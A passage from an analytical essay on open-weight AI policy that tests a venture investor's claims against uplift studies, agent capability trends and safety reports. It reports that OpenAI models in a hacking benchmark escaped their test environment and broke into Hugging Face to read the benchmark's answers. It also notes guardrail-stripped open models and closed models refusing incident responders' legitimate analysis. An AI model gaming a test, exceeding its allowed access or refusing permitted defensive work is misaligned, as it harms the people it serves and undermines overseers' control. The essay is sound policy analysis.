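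Commercial reasons could explain Meta's retreat at least as well as legal caution. A company that gives away its weights pays for the training and lets rivals build on the result, as DeepSeek did with Llama. Meta could accept that while it earned its money from advertising and wanted other developers to adopt its technology. Giving away weights is less attractive to a company that hopes to sell access to its models or keep a technical lead. This is an inference from Meta's incentives, and legal caution may also have played a part.

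Meta's return to open weights in October 2026 is also evidence against a purely legal explanation of China's lead. By then SB 53 had been in force for nine months and the European Commission could impose fines, so Meta faced more binding rules on model development than when it pulled back from open weights. Fear of liability probably discouraged some releases, especially by startups that could not survive a lawsuit, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of China's lead.

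### The 2026 debate over bans

In 2026 the debate in Washington moved from state safety bills to open weights. Mozilla wrote in September that policymakers had debated and rejected a ban within about six weeks. A ban would have hurt startups far more than an impact report would, because it could have removed the models they build on. Its rejection makes it harder to call American policy simply hostile to openness, but developers still have some reason to be nervous because a ban was debated at all.

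Some lawmakers still want to restrict Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the models' spread through American business. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the chairs found companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, the coding tool that a16z had backed. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

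Appenzeller would presumably welcome more American models. The proposed ban is harder for his side to argue against, because it follows his own advice to regulate how models are used and not how they are developed. A startup with a product built on Kimi or Qwen would still have to replace the model and repeat its fine-tuning before it could sell to the government.

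## Whether open weights make misuse easier and mistakes permanent

Appenzeller doubts that restricting open models would prevent serious harm, though if it did, the burden on startups and researchers might be justified. In the December conversation he complains that people who talk about AI safety have "no clear threat model", meaning no agreed account of who would do what damage and how. He gives four reasons: models only repeat what is already online, they cannot work alone for long, their size is a poor guide to how dangerous they are, and criminals can get strong models from abroad anyway.

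### Repeating what is already online

Appenzeller responds to the fear that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon by saying that models "can't really innovate". He calls them "echoes of the past", an image he borrows from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He argues that developers train models on the internet, so if a model gives a clear answer, a Google search would usually have found the same information.

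This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a framework around the idea in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Kapoor discussed in TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, then describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and finally asks what risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. The NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, concluded the same year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It also recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

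The result depends on what a model is compared with. Appenzeller compares it with a search engine, but a developer about to publish weights can instead choose the models already available, and that test gets easier to pass with every release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can compound. If ten successive releases each raised a risk by 5%, the risk would rise by 63% in total, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

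The evidence on whether AI models help more than a search engine has moved away from Appenzeller's view but hasn't settled the question. Researchers measure this "uplift" by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Laws and treaties make it risky to test people on the dangerous tasks themselves, so participants work on harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Early trials found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues note that these trials had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. In 2025 Anthropic tested models without the relevant safeguards and found that they helped substantially more than the internet alone. Larger studies still need to confirm this.

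A search engine is also a poor substitute for practical skill. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, which people usually learn to do in the laboratory. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures. The result is good evidence that models can provide help that a search engine doesn't, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use a model to carry out an attack.

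The claim that models cannot innovate has held up least well. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems built to assist scientists have rediscovered findings that nobody had yet published, so no search could have found them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, describe how AI has since solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Closed models usually reach such abilities first, but open ones have so far followed within months.

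### Working alone

Appenzeller thinks the fear that AI will take over the world is "a little bit drummed up". He says anyone who uses models knows they need constant supervision. He gives them "a couple of minutes or a couple of hours" alone on very simple tasks.

That was a fair description of many agents in 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mozilla found that the length of task closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 4.5-fold in the year after Appenzeller spoke.

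In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark when they exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reach the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to read the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders took many thousands of actions and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites Bloomberg's estimate that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

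Beyang Liu had told The a16z Show that there was "absolutely no danger" of a model acquiring a mind of its own and trying to "reach out of the computer" to kill someone. These models did reach out of the computer, but to cheat on a test, not to hurt anybody. Hugging Face's monitoring caught them, and the company found no tampering with its public models. The incident was far from a takeover, but it undercuts Appenzeller's reason for dismissing one, which is that models left alone soon get stuck.

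Criminals may already be using similar agents deliberately. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack that same month. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* said the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

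### Size and danger

Appenzeller's third reason is more convincing. A developer can train a fairly small model on one subject, such as rockets, and make it quite capable in that subject. He therefore has "a hard time making a correlation between large and safety". A threshold based on training compute could miss a small model trained on a dangerous subject while covering a larger general-purpose model that is harmless.

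Evidence from biology supports Appenzeller. Many AI tools trained on biological data are far smaller than the models behind chatbots, and some can do things that chatbots cannot. Researchers used one to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the best tools were both risky and open to anyone. A second study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

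The same evidence weakens his first claim, because a tool that designs a new virus does more than repeat what is already on the internet. It also doesn't follow that lawmakers should leave development alone. If a model's size is a poor guide to danger, a regulator can test what the model can do. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

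A model's size is also a better guide to hacking risk than to biological risk. Hiscott and colleagues recount that the American government intervened over the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6. All three were frontier models, which are usually the most expensive to train. A compute threshold could be a rough first filter for such models, but small biological tools would need a separate test.

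### Strong models from abroad

Appenzeller tells Perault that he can easily download models from China, or from Mistral in France, however the United States regulates its own companies. "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules," he says, so he sees little benefit in making development harder for American developers.

This argument holds only if foreign models are at least as capable as the ones a restriction would hold back, which is true for most American open releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as approaching the performance of the American frontier, and Raschka estimated in December that its successor was about three months ahead of Amazon's best open model. Blocking Amazon's release would therefore have kept very little from a criminal. Publishing the weights of the best closed model, however, would give everybody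 at least three months of progress at once, and perhaps six or seven months in cybersecurity, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. If the weights stayed closed, defenders could use that time to fix software before attackers had an equally good tool.

The argument also depends on foreign labs continuing to publish their models. Nothing obliges them to, and Meta's retreat from open weights showed how quickly a major supplier can change its policy. Moonshot AI already restricts how large hosts may sell access to Kimi K3. If Chinese labs kept their best models for paying customers, American releases would matter much more to anyone looking for a model to misuse.

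Appenzeller also assumes that America cannot affect the supply of foreign models. Yet DeepSeek built one of its models on Meta's Llama, so American releases can make foreign ones better. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, partly agrees with Appenzeller. He argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* that a ban on Chinese models would not stop criminals, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and to stop companies from distilling closed models on an industrial scale. Both measures are meant to weaken the foreign models that Appenzeller's argument depends on.

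Appenzeller's claim that bad guys ignore rules also raises a problem for his own remedy, a law on harmful use, because that law has to bind the people doing the harm. A company developing models has an address, investors and lawyers, so it will probably obey a rule on development. If one country's rules achieve little because models cross borders, countries could also try to agree on common ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of open-weight misuse a shared international interest for this reason.

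### After the weights are out

None of the four claims deals with the main objection to open weights, that a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. Websites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find another copy or keep one on a private machine. The developer cannot see what that person does with the model or make anyone install an update.

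The developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake after release. According to Forlini, the American government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 in June 2026, after reports that users could get around its safeguards on hacking. The block was bad for developers who had built apps on the model, but the model later returned. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working even after an order to withdraw them.

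Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose guardrails were deliberately removed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* compared models on terrorist misuse and found almost no guardrails on such versions.

Safeguards on closed models are far from perfect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at about 50% when they had ten attempts. But those attempts pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can notice them, close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once.

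The difference matters for Appenzeller's own example of good regulation, the filters that image-generation sites use to catch child sexual abuse material. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a speaker cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, that offenders prefer open models. They can run these models offline on their own devices, where, according to the talk, there are few if any chances to moderate or detect the images. The law is as clear as Appenzeller says, but the filters he praises don't cover models that offenders run on their own devices.

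Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons and spent much of his career defending free software, puts the objection more dramatically. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he says in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, and he sees no sure way to defuse it. The comparison doesn't fit most open models, which help people write code or summarise documents. Lessig thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open models might be the only way for poorer countries to get AI. He worried that later models would be published before anyone knew how to control them.

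Appenzeller does not answer this argument in the essay or the December conversation. He could extend his fourth claim to say that foreign weights are just as impossible to recall, so an American restriction would not make the world's models any safer. That is a reasonable answer for a model no more capable than those already available, but not for the first open model capable enough to be dangerous, whichever country it comes from.

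### Testing and filtering before release

If a developer can decide only once whether to release a model, it has to first test the kinds of altered versions a malicious user might make. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It delayed the release, trained versions to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and measured how capable they became. The altered versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would pose no greater danger than existing models already did.

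This applies the marginal-risk framework, and it is a better test than checking whether the unaltered model refuses bad requests. Its weakness is the baseline. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI measured against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Developers that do not test carefully can therefore partly determine what a careful developer decides.

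Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering harmful material from its training data, which leaves a later user less to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, since much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

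Filtering training data fits oddly with Appenzeller's position. If models really only play back their training data, removing the dangerous parts should work well. But only the developer can do that, before release, and Appenzeller wants lawmakers to leave that stage alone. He might still prefer that developers filter voluntarily.

### The case for security through openness

Appenzeller's firm signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter whose signatories say openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety". They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open models let many teams look for weaknesses and give defenders the same tools as attackers.

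The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this. The attacker was a closed company's own system, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. Hugging Face's security team first asked closed models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

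People drew different lessons from this. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to supply them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face was more careful in its own account. It called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

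That advice is sound, and today it usually means using open weights. Closed developers could make their models more useful to security teams by verifying those teams and relaxing the safeguards for them, much as OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first. But a small company would still have to wait for approval in the middle of an attack and send its data to someone else's servers. However, a model that examines attack code for anyone will also examine it for attackers.

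Whether equal access favours defenders depends on the field. A company can repair software within hours of finding a flaw. In biology, Amodei worries that capable models could help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He presents this as something to test before release, not as an established fact. If he is right, giving both sides the same model would help the attacker far more than the defender.

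Open weights have a clearer benefit for independent safety research. DeepSeek's R1 let outside researchers study the internal workings of a model close to the frontier, as well as its answers, without asking its developer for permission. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay on the trade-off, counts faster safety research as a way that open models could reduce the much larger risk of AI escaping human control. The essay also roughly estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The number is one person's judgement, but it puts both effects on the same scale.

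The signatories cite open-source software to argue that a system is safer when many people can inspect it. Lessig calls the comparison "obviously fallacious", which is too strong, since outside testers do find real faults in models. But the comparison fails when somebody tries to fix those faults. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty lines, explain why they fail and propose a correction that others can check. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers seldom know which of them produce a bad behaviour. The usual repair is more training, which may not remove the fault completely and may change something else. Attackers can also study an open model to find attacks that work on similar closed ones.

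A repaired model still has to replace the existing copies. Many Linux machines also run old versions, but their owners generally want security updates because the flaws put them at risk. When a model's flaw is that it helps people harm others, the users whose copies most need fixing have the best reason to keep the old version.
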